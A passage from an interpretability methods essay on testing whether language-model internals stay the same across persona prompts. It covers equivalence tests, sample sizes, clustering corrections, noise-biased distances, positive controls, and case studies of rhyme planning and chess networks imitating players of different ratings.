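where the sums run over the persona's tokens and $\bar h_p$ is the average activation. If $E$ is 0.1 for the accountant and 0.3 for the captain, the feature lists describe 90% of the variation for one and 70% for the other, so a missing captain feature may simply be in the unexplained part. Equal errors are reassuring only up to a point, since the small dictionaries of Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt activations well with features that mostly failed to match the reference.

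The content of the unexplained part, $h-\hat h$, also matters. A researcher can put the same reply after both prompts and train a probe on $h-\hat h$ to tell the prompts apart. If the probe succeeds on new questions and new wordings, the dictionary has missed something that differs between the prompts. A researcher can also replace the network's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, and check whether this worsens predictions more under one persona than the other.

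Researchers should test any claim about a single feature on several dictionaries. If five runs all contain a feature that separates the captain from the accountant on the same tokens, that feature is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the most reproducible and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary one. However, dictionaries trained on the same text can all lack the same feature. Keeping only reproducible features will also tend to remove those for rare spellings, which is useful in a study of beliefs but a mistake in a study of dialect. Comparing thousands of features also produces some differences by chance, so the results need a statistical correction.

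When individual features don't match between runs, the subspaces they span may still be similar. One can check this by computing the overlap between the subspaces spanned by the features that differ between the personas in each dictionary, as Nadaf did for reckless and cautious writers. This works best for small groups of features, because 500 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space already have an overlap of 0.5 with any other 500. A high overlap also doesn't show where each persona lies within the subspace, so the captain and the accountant could be at opposite ends of it.

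Comparing raw scores avoids the errors in the two numerical examples. The raw scores are 2.1 and 1.9 in the first example, and 3 and 3 in the second. But feature directions are not at right angles, so a raw score also includes some of the activation along neighbouring directions. A change in the "minutes" score might come partly from "ship". Important differences are therefore worth checking with a separate probe on the activations, trained on texts in which ships and minutes vary independently.

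Causal tests can show whether a feature matters for behaviour, but a negative result is hard to interpret. Danilov and colleagues found in a preliminary check that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to, probably because other features and tokens carried the same information. Steering has a clearer effect, but often at strengths the network would never reach by itself. Steering shows that a direction can produce captain-like behaviour, but not that the captain prompt works through that direction.

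A closer test is to run the captain prompt but set a group of features to the strengths they have under the accountant prompt, leaving the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't capture unchanged. If the model's next words become more like the accountant's, the group carries some of the difference. If they stay the same, the difference may lie in the part the dictionary doesn't capture.

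## How much data a claim of invariance needs

*Invariance* means that an internal quantity differs between personas by less than a stated amount. Suppose a researcher asks the model 20 questions about cooking times, once with the captain prompt and once with the accountant prompt, measures how active some direction is, and finds no significant average difference between the prompts. This result is weak evidence of invariance, because 20 questions are usually too few to detect a real difference of modest size.

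### What a non-significant difference leaves open

A question with all its paraphrases and sampled answers forms one *prompt cluster*. Each cluster gives one difference between the two readings. If *sd* is the standard deviation of these differences, their average over $n$ clusters has a standard error of $sd/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.22 *sd* for 20 clusters.

A true difference of 0.2 sd is then only 0.89 standard errors from zero, while significance at the 5% level requires 1.96. The chance of reaching significance is about

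$$
P(Z > 1.96 - 0.89) \approx 0.14
$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. So the study detects the difference about one time in seven. It would need 197 clusters to raise this chance, called the *power* of the test, to 80%.

Very large studies have the opposite problem, because even an effect far too small to matter is statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what models can report about their own computation, makes this point about its own sample of more than 11,000 paired trials. The same applies to persona comparisons. Activations depend on every word of the prompt, so with enough questions they will differ significantly between almost any two persona prompts. A researcher who wants to claim invariance has to define how small a difference must be to count as negligible, then show that the actual difference is that small.

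### Two one-sided tests

The *equivalence margin* is the largest difference that still counts as no difference for the question asked. The researcher fixes it before seeing the data, then tests the hypothesis that the true value is higher under the captain prompt than under the accountant prompt by at least the margin, and the hypothesis that it is lower by at least the margin. Rejecting both at the 5% level supports the claim that the difference is smaller than the margin. Statisticians call this procedure *TOST*, for "two one-sided tests". It gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

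Here are four invented studies with a margin of 0.2 sd:

| Clusters | Average difference (sd) | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Smaller than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | −0.32 to 0.42 | No | Undecided |
| 400 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 900 | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes |
| 400 | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.43 | Yes | No |

The first two studies look alike if they report only that the difference was not significant. But the first could not have passed the equivalence test whatever average it found, because its interval is 0.74 sd wide and an interval wider than 0.4 sd cannot fit within the margin.

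Undecided results are common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, analysed 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy of it. In 1,207 of them, the data established neither that accuracy differed significantly nor that the difference was below 2 percentage points. Singh's counts also imply that 11 comparisons established both, like the third study in the table.

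An equivalence test on an average can also miss differences that cancel out. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. A persona effect that is positive in stories and negative in lists would also cancel out, which is another reason to test the two formats separately and report how widely the differences vary.

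### Justifying the margin

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. Choosing a margin is harder than running the test, because no formula can determine how large a difference must be to matter.

For personas, the margin could be the shift in the reading between paraphrases of the captain prompt. Passing the test would then mean that changing the persona shifts the reading no more than rewording the prompt does. If the reading is very sensitive to wording, as Noël's directions were, this margin is wide and the claim of invariance is weak.

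Another option is to base the margin on behaviour. The researcher steers the model along the direction in increasing steps, finds the smallest shift that changes its answers, and sets the margin well below that shift. This ties the margin to an effect on the model's answers, though only for the behaviours tested.

The margin must also be smaller than the effect a rival explanation predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should use tools instead of extended reasoning, used a margin of 5 percentage points. As it acknowledges, the rival explanation predicted an effect of 5 points or more, so passing the equivalence test did not rule out an effect at that threshold.

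A margin in standard deviations is convenient for planning but can be misleading, because the standard deviation includes measurement noise. With a noisier probe, the same margin of 0.2 sd corresponds to a larger difference in activation. It is safer to set the margin in the units of the reading and use the standard deviation only to calculate the sample size.

Having little data is also no reason to widen the margin. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of confounds in a sycophancy benchmark, set a margin of ±4.5 percentage points in advance and used it to confirm one null result on 196 items. For a smaller set of items, it used a bound of ±15.2 points. An effect within that bound could still be large, so the paper rightly calls the result unresolved.

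### From the margin to the number of prompts

The number of clusters follows from the rule for passing. At the 5% level, the observed average must be closer to zero than

$$
\text{margin} - 1.645 \times \frac{sd}{\sqrt{n}}
$$

If the true difference is zero, the observed average falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, the expression above must therefore equal 1.282 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

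$$
n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282) \times sd}{\text{margin}}\right)^2
$$

A margin of 0.2 sd requires about 215 clusters and a margin of 0.1 sd about 860, because halving the margin quadruples the sample.

This is the most favourable case, since two persona prompts rarely have exactly the same effect. If the true difference is half the margin, the observed average is likely to fail on only one side. The 1.282 becomes 0.842, but the average now has only half the margin as room for error:

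| Margin | Clusters if the true difference is zero | Clusters if it is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 sd | 35 | 99 |
| 0.2 sd | 215 | 619 |
| 0.1 sd | 857 | 2,474 |

Singh's toolkit uses a z-value of 0.842 when the true difference is zero and describes the result as 80% power. The actual power is about 60%, because the test can fail on either side, with a probability of 20% each. For example, the toolkit recommends 2,164 items to certify a compressed model within 2 points on the MMLU benchmark, but 80% power takes about 3,000. Correcting the error also reverses Singh's warning that detecting a difference takes more items than certifying equivalence at the same margin. For 0.2 sd, detection takes 197 clusters and equivalence takes 215.

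Lu and colleagues' 240 shared questions would be just enough to test two personas for invariance at a margin of 0.2 sd. Nadaf's 12 questions per domain, which served a different purpose, would be enough only for a margin of about 0.85 sd.

### Bounds for studies without a margin

A study that never set a margin can still report how large an effect its data rule out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT*, tested whether newer versions of three language models grade research proposals more harshly than older ones. For each planned test that found no effect, they reported the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would have passed.

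They call this number an *exclusion bound*, because the data exclude effects at least that large at the 5% level. They reserve the term "equivalence" for margins fixed in advance. Every data set passes an equivalence test at some margin, so a researcher who chooses the margin afterwards can always claim equivalence.

Zhang and Yang also give the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that an ordinary test for a difference would find 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.842. Three of their results, in standard deviations of the scores, are:

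| Question | Proposals | Estimate | Exclusion bound | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does giving both versions the same facts narrow the gap between them? | 128 | +0.060 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| Does revising a proposal with one judge's feedback help more than generic revision, as scored by other judges? | 20 | +0.062 | 0.262 | 0.338 |
| In the Mistral models, does a list of a proposal's real defects narrow the gap more than a mismatched list? | 33 | −0.082 | 0.427 | 0.588 |

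The first two estimates are almost the same, but the second is consistent with an effect nearly twice as large. Zhang and Yang call the third result inconclusive in their appendix, but in the main text they call it null and treat it as a failed replication of an earlier effect of +0.214. The 95% interval for the Mistral models runs from −0.493 to +0.329, which includes +0.214, so the effect may exist in Mistral too.

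Persona studies could report the same two numbers for every null result. A reader who cares about differences of 0.3 standard deviations could then tell that the first design was adequate and the third was not.

### Counting independent observations

All these calculations depend on counting $n$ correctly. Fifty answers to one prompt resemble each other more than answers to fifty different prompts, so they contain less information. The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard correction, the *design effect*, to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With $m$ observations in each cluster, it is

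$$
1 + (m-1)\rho
$$

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. With 200 prompts, 50 samples each and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.5 = 25.5$, so the 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 390 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the standard error about five times too small.

More samples from the same prompts hardly help. At $\rho = 0.5$, 200 prompts are equivalent to at most $200/0.5 = 400$ independent answers, however many times each is sampled, and five samples per prompt already give 333. Doubling the prompts to 400 and keeping five samples each gives 667, while collecting only a fifth as many total answers as the original design.

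A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item of a benchmark ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among the ratings, so the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking a judge model ten times whether an answer is in character therefore adds little to asking once.

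Repeating a run adds no information when the result is the same every time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, ran its 225 items repeatedly at temperature 0, where the model nearly always gives the same answer. Counting every run as a separate observation would have raised the sample size from 225 to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Running a fixed continuation a second time after the same prompt also adds no information.

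Researchers often use the wrong correlation or correct for it twice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the correlation of the *differences* between two models, and a comparison of two personas should also use differences. A hard question may raise the reading under both prompts, and subtraction removes that shared effect. A researcher who first averages the 50 samples for each prompt has already made the correction, so they should use 200 as $n$, with the standard deviation of those 200 averages, and should not divide by the design effect.

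Different prompts can also be clustered, for example by topic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. At that correlation, 250 cooking questions in ten groups of 25, such as eggs and pasta, provide about as much information as 74 independent questions. Correcting for clustering is also unreliable with so few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the corrected standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation well.

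The choice of unit of analysis can decide whether an invariance claim holds. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf tested how selective an edit to the trained model was, using a margin of 0.4 standard deviations fixed beforehand. The 95% interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, inside the margin, but Nadaf calculated it by treating 195 rows from only 75 prompts as independent. If the interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{195/75}$, it runs from about −0.48 to 0.28 and the test fails. Nadaf acknowledges that an analysis at the level of prompts fails to detect an effect but does not bound its size.

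### Many personas, and every pair

Even a perfect comparison of the captain with the accountant covers only those two characters. Suppose a researcher compares $P$ personas with the Assistant, using $n$ questions for each. If the true differences vary across personas with standard deviation $\tau$, and the remaining errors are independent, the variance of the average difference is

$$
\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{sd^2}{P\,n}
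$$

Adding questions shrinks only the second term. Shrinking the first requires more personas, just as adding test items could not substitute for adding wordings in Noël's generalizability coefficients.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* correctly treats the persona as the unit of analysis in a check on truth probes. It scored 14,400 statements for 30 personas but averaged over the statements before testing, so its tests had 30 observations. Danilov and colleagues built an axis from the Assistant to role-play with 40 prompts that rotated through only four personas. They then tested whether steering with a feature moved the model along this axis, using another 40 prompts and comparing the feature with 40 random ones from the dictionary. The test supports a claim about new prompts, but four personas are too few to support a claim about personas in general.

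*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recorded activations for 1,000 personas, which is enough for a general claim about the kinds of persona it sampled. Its intervals come from repeatedly drawing 80% of those personas without replacement. The draws overlap heavily, so the intervals are too narrow to show the uncertainty about a new set of personas, and for a simple average they would be half the correct width.

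A small average difference isn't enough to show invariance either, because opposite effects can cancel, as they did among the financial agents in *FinPersona-Bench*. Invariance requires nearly every persona to stay within the margin. If 30 randomly chosen personas all do, up to 9.5% of the population could still lie outside it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 personas, all within the margin. The sample must also be drawn at random from a defined population, such as the 275 roles of Lu and colleagues.

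Comparing each persona only with the Assistant can hide a difference between two personas. The captain might be 0.15 sd above the Assistant and the accountant 0.15 sd below, so both pass at a margin of 0.2 sd but differ from each other by 0.3 sd. A claim that ten personas are all alike requires all 45 pairs to pass.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari et al., 2026) tested all pairs of eight models for equivalence, after human raters had scored the models' answers against expert references. All 28 pairs passed with a margin of 5 percentage points, but only 24 passed with a margin of 3, so the claim that all eight models are equivalent fails at the stricter margin.

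A claim that requires every pair to pass needs no correction for multiple tests. If even one pair truly differs by more than the margin, the overall claim can succeed only if that pair passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives this argument for the two tests within TOST, and it also holds for 45 pairs. A researcher who instead reports each pair as a separate finding does need a correction. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that use tools, made five separate equivalence claims and divided its 5% error rate by five. It labelled the claims exploratory because a reviewer had suggested the margin after the results were in.

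Testing every pair lowers power, because any of the 45 tests can fail. With a margin of 0.2 sd and true differences of zero, about 500 clusters are enough for at least an 80% chance that all 45 pairs pass, compared with 215 for a single pair.

### Distances that noise makes larger

So far the reading has been a single number, which can be positive or negative. Persona studies often compare whole vectors by their distance, which can't be negative, so noise always pushes it up. Write each sample average as the true average plus an error, $\bar x = \mu_x + e_x$ and $\bar y = \mu_y + e_y$. If the errors are independent and average zero, the cross terms vanish and

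$$
E\|\bar x - \bar y\|^2 = \|\mu_x - \mu_y\|^2 + E\|e_x\|^2 + E\|e_y\|^2
$$

Suppose an activation has 5,000 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and each persona has 100 answers. Each error term is then $5000/100 = 50$, so the expected squared distance between the two personas' sample averages is 100 even if their true averages are identical.

The bias also depends on how many answers each persona has. Lu and colleagues required only ten surviving answers to compute a vector for a role. A role with ten answers would have an error term of 500 in this example, so a character that the model often refuses to play could look far from all the others just because its average is noisy.

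Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Their remedy, which *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) analyses in detail, is to split the data into two independent halves $A$ and $B$ and multiply the difference from one half by the difference from the other:

$$
d^2_{\text{cv}} = (\bar x_A - \bar y_A)\cdot(\bar x_B - \bar y_B)
$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages zero and the estimate's expected value is the true squared distance. In the example with identical personas, this estimate is usually within about 6 of zero, while the ordinary squared distance is near 100. If the captain prompt shifted every number by 0.1, the true squared distance would be 50. The cross-validated estimate would average 50 and the ordinary one 150. In real activations, a few large, correlated dimensions can dominate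 the noise, so the estimates can vary more than they do in this example.

Caplette and Lippé (2026) show in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* that this estimate equals the average distance between conditions minus the average distance within them, both measured across halves. For the personas, it measures how much further the captain is from the accountant than each is from itself. The estimate can be negative, so it can be used to test whether the true distance is zero. For an invariance claim, only the upper limit matters, because a true squared distance cannot be negative.

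The halves must contain different prompt clusters. If paraphrases of one question appear in both, they share errors and the bias returns. Caplette and Lippé also propose a more precise version that adds distances measured within the same half, but it assumes that the errors of the two conditions are unrelated. Two personas answering the same questions break that assumption, so the simpler formula is safer for persona studies, although its variance is larger. According to *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020), splitting the data into $M$ parts multiplies the variance by $M/(M-1)$, which doubles it for two parts but adds only 11% for ten.

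Noise also lowers similarity scores, as it did for Yoo and colleagues' Swahili axes. Caplette and Lippé note that cross-validation cannot fully correct this bias for correlations. Averaging the activations before computing the correlation reduces it, but averaging many noisy correlations does not.

### Thousands of features at once

Comparing personas across a feature dictionary involves many tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 features at the 5% level and none differs between the personas, about 500 will still be significant by chance. The Holm correction limits the probability of even one false finding, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. After Zhang and Yang applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 11 results, the apparent harshness of one newer model (p ≈ 0.045) was no longer significant.

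Nadaf's rule is to correct tests together if the researcher could have picked the best result from among them. This clearly applies to a search through a whole dictionary of features, but not to a test of a single feature chosen before the experiment.

Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce false positives but make real differences easier to miss. With 100 clusters, an uncorrected test detects a difference of 0.3 sd in one feature 85% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance level by 10,000 lowers this to about 6%, so finding no differences after correction is very weak evidence of invariance.

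Testing every feature for equivalence takes less data than one might expect. With a margin of 0.2 sd and no true differences, about 870 clusters would give at least an 80% chance that all 10,000 features pass. This calculation assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which is unrealistic for features that are rarely active.

Margins in standard deviations are also misleading for rare features. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of the accountant's answers and 2% of the captain's, independently across questions. The difference is only about 0.06 sd, so the feature would easily pass as invariant even though the captain uses it twice as often. For such features, a margin on the ratio of the two frequencies makes more sense.

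### Measures that cannot detect a difference

A measure that never changes will pass any equivalence test. A probe that always returns 4 gives the same average for every persona, with no sampling error. Before claiming invariance, a researcher needs a *positive control*, a comparison with a known difference that the same measure should detect with the same amount of data.

Narrow confidence intervals do not make up for too little data. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict a model's errors from its activations, beyond what the model's confidence already predicts. On a model with 896 numbers per activation, probes trained on fewer than about 400,000 tokens found almost no signal, and repeated runs gave very similar results, so a researcher with only that much data could have reported a precise but false null result. A clear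 signal appeared above about 540,000 tokens.

The control must also fail the equivalence test at the chosen margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing tokens to different parts of a network. All ten pairs of similar designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.03 in the training loss, but only five were at 0.02. The control was a different type of router, whose loss was 0.033 lower, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041. The measure detected this difference, and the control failed the test at 0.03. It would have passed at 0.05, the widest margin in the study, so passing at that margin can't distinguish the similar designs from the different one.

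Zhang and Yang tested whether revising a proposal for one judge exploits that judge's quirks. In their positive control, revision raised scores by 0.304 standard deviations, so the setup could detect improvement. But it could not detect small quirks, since effects between 0.10 and 0.25 remained compatible with the data.

In a persona study, the control should resemble the effect being tested. If the claim is that the captain and the accountant track cooking time in the same way, a good control changes the time, for instance from nine minutes to four. If the reading does not change then, its stability across personas is not evidence for the claim. A cruder control, such as replacing the egg question with a poem, would show only that the measure responds to something. The size of the change also matters, because a probe may detect a difference of five minutes but miss a difference of one.

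Interventions also need positive controls. When swapping activations between two personas leaves a planned rhyme unchanged, this supports invariance only if the same swap can change the rhyme in cases where the plans are known to differ.

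## A worked case: does a plan inside the model depend on the speaker?

Rhyming couplets are a good way to test whether a plan depends on the speaker, because the plan is a single word and there is a natural moment to look for it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a poet may choose "rabbit" and write the next line to end with it, or may start writing and find a rhyme at the last moment. A language model could do either.

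### The rhyme test

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the carrot line to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They studied the model with a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses features to predict the output of the feed-forward layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The planned word therefore also shaped the words leading up to it.

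According to Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, the strongest evidence concerns where the intervention works. The Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time, and the ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a word made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the model improvised the rest or the transcoder lacked the right features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which introduces a method for translating activations into ordinary text, reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also plans to end a couplet with "rabbit".

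*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a plan as an internal representation that causes the model to write the planned word later (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that make the planned word fit (*backward planning*). Reading "rabbit" from the activations would not be enough to meet this definition. The paper gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although counting takes no planning.

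### What open models do

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". Only the 14B model chose "an" reliably. Its features for "accountant" were already active when it chose the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Boosting such features helped the 4B and 8B models choose "an", so these models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

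Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, the larger models rhymed with the new sound up to about 40% of the time. But they did little to prepare for the new rhyme, since the lines they wrote under this steering led up to it no better than their original lines did.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, are more optimistic. They tested 23 open models and concluded that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters up. They took the difference between the average activations for first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in every model. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models fill in the missing word. The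 word they filled in belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance.

I don't find either result decisive. Changing the activation at the last word is much like changing the word itself, so it would also redirect a model that looks back for a rhyme only when it has to produce one. Such a model could also pass the fill-in test if it ends its line as soon as a rhyming word fits. Their question-answering test is stronger. In all 23 models, steering from one answer to another, such as from "eye" to "heart", also shifted the choice between "an" and "a" before the answer. But this requires planning only a word or so ahead.

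Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated what a model encodes from what it uses. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected 63% of the lines at the best layer. In the other models the replacement hardly ever worked, because their rhymes still depended on the last word of the first line. A researcher relying on the probe alone would have found a plan at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B that the model does not use.

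Small models show even less evidence of planning at the line break. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met their criteria for planning, and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. On programming problems, the same model planned some tokens and improvised others. For example, when it sorted a list by the second element of each entry, it wrote a comma partly because features for the "1" it would write several tokens later were already active. Suppressing those features made it close the bracket instead.

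In a September 2026 stress test, Jacopin looked for the line-break site in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, a word injected at the line break became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of that line did not change to match it.

Jacopin might have injected the wrong features, so a further test injected none. It used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin copied the activation at the line break from one poem to the other, at every layer, and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied (p = 0.12). By Jacopin's calculation, the design could detect a redirection rate of 1.4%.

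That figure treats the lines as independent, but they came from only seven pairs of prompts. Even with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the 1,260 lines would be equivalent to about 127 independent ones, so the real resolution is coarser. The possible effect was also limited, because Gemma 2 2B completed its own rhyme in only 28% of lines without the patch, and even a perfect patch would probably not do much better. The test would have detected an effect near 28%, but it could have missed a plan that mattered in a few percent of lines. Jacopin treats the result as a boundary condition on the Haiku finding, not a refutation, which seems right for a model this small.

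### How much planning varies without a persona

None of these experiments changed the persona, yet the evidence of planning varied widely:

| What changed | Model and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Qwen-3 14B, steering and switching off features | Prepares for "accountant" by choosing "an", but hardly prepares a line for its rhyme |
| Model size | Gemma-3, patching the line break at all layers | Redirects 0% of lines at 12B and 67% at 27B |
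| Model family | Largest model of each family, same patch | Redirects 67% of lines in Gemma-3-27B, 1% in Qwen3-32B and 2% in Llama-3.1-70B |
| First line | Gemma-3-27B, patching the best layer | Redirects 40% to 90% of lines, depending on the pair of poems |
| Next token | Gemma-2-2B, programming problems | Plans for some tokens and improvises others |

Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally had higher planning scores than their base versions. Instruction tuning gives a model its Assistant persona, but it also makes the model better at rhyming, so the comparison cannot isolate an effect of the persona.

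Within one model and one task, a difference between personas has to exceed the differences between first lines and between wordings of the same persona prompt. It can be smaller than the differences between models, though variation across models and tasks limits how far the result would generalise. For example, a persona effect on couplets in Gemma-3-27B might be absent when the same model writes code or when another model writes couplets.

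### A persona-swap test for couplets

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a plan inside a language model changes when the persona does. The closest work is about truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that persona prompts hardly moved false claims toward "true", but deeper forms of character training had a measurable effect, most clearly in the larger model. So even if an experiment found that persona prompts had no effect on planning, training the model to be the character might still have one.

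To test planning, a researcher could compare a skilled poet with a person who cannot rhyme:

1. Choose a model that uses the line break, such as Gemma-3-27B. In Llama-3.1-70B, a patch there would do almost nothing under any persona.
2. Write about ten prompts for each persona, matched in length. After each one, give the same request and the same first line. Put the first line in the model's own turn, because readings at a user's words may not reflect the persona the model is playing.
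3. Let the model finish the couplets freely, and check that the poet rhymes and the non-rhymer doesn't.
4. Record the activation at the line break, where the model has not yet written anything of its own, and score how strongly it favours each rhyme. Build the scoring direction from runs without a persona, so that it doesn't fit one speaker better by design.
5. Within each persona, patch in the line break from a poem with a different rhyme and see whether the ending changes.
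6. Patch between personas. Copy the line break from the poet's run into the non-rhymer's run with the same first line, and then do the reverse.

Counting new rhymes in step 5 would make a persona effect almost certain, because the non-rhymer avoids rhymes whatever the line break contains. It is better to measure how far the patch shifts the probabilities of all possible last words. Some of that shift comes from disturbing the network at all, so the researcher should subtract the shift from a donor poem with the *same* rhyme, a control that Jacopin also used:

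$$
M_p = D_p(\text{different rhyme}) - D_p(\text{same rhyme})
$$

Here $D_p$ is the size of the shift under persona $p$, and the persona effect is $M_{\text{poet}} - M_{\text{non-rhymer}}$. The poet's $M$ is also the positive control.

Placebo prompts are especially important here because "you cannot rhyme" works as an instruction as well as a description. One placebo should describe a character whose job has nothing to do with verse, such as the tax accountant. Another should say that the model's *neighbour* cannot rhyme. The researcher should also try a plain request for a second line that doesn't rhyme, with no character. If that request changes the line break as much as the persona does, the effect probably comes from the kind of line requested rather than who is speaking.

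If the margin is the shift between two wordings of the poet prompt, a claim of invariance would probably need many more first lines than existing studies used. Ma and Rui used five pairs of poems, and their interval of 48% to 78% for the redirection rate implies a standard deviation of roughly 19 percentage points between pairs. If the difference between two personas varied as much from pair to pair, five pairs could support a margin no smaller than about 25 points. A margin of 10 points would need about 30 pairs, even if the true difference were zero.

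### Chess at stated ratings

Part of this is easier in chess because players have numerical ratings and a program can score each move. Some chess networks also take the rating as a direct input, so a researcher can change the simulated player from novice to expert by changing only the rating. This removes the confounds of wording and prompt length.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did this with Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' moves. They chose positions where Maia-2 blundered when imitating low-rated players but found the best move when imitating high-rated ones. Probes for 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each concept. On new positions at the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from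 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0%. So Maia-2 seems to retain much of what it needs for a strong move when it imitates a weak player.

The retraining is better evidence for this than the probes are. Maia-2 extracts features of the board before the rating has any influence, and later layers add to them, so a probe for facts about the board should work at almost any rating. The equivalence test that Jiao and colleagues report, with a margin of 1 percentage point, compares probe accuracy before and after steering, not between ratings. Their concepts describe only the current position, and they leave planning over several moves to future work.

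Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that the computation itself changes with the rating. Litman switched off each of the 128 attention heads in Maia-3, a related network, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in the score of a chosen move. The *causal centre of mass* is the average layer at which these changes arise:

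$$
\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}
$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total change from switching off the heads in layer $\ell$ one at a time. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the centre moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest ratings, depending on the piece. This analysis included only positions where Maia-3 preferred the same move at every rating, so a different choice of move can't explain the shift.

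As a control, Litman also measured other moves in the same positions. Even blunders moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. A knight's attack on king and queen moved about 0.5 layers more than the best other move did, and only this excess is specific to the tactic. The excess was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping intervals, so a deeper layer does not mean a longer plan.

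Neither study therefore shows whether a stronger rating makes the network look further ahead. A test could build on *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which examines how chess networks represent future positions, including longer plans and alternative moves. A researcher could select positions where Maia plays the same first move at ratings of 1000 and 2000, but where that move is good only because of a later one, and then patch the information about the later move. If the patch changed the first move only at 2000, the choice at that rating would depend on a plan in a way that the choice at 1000 did not.

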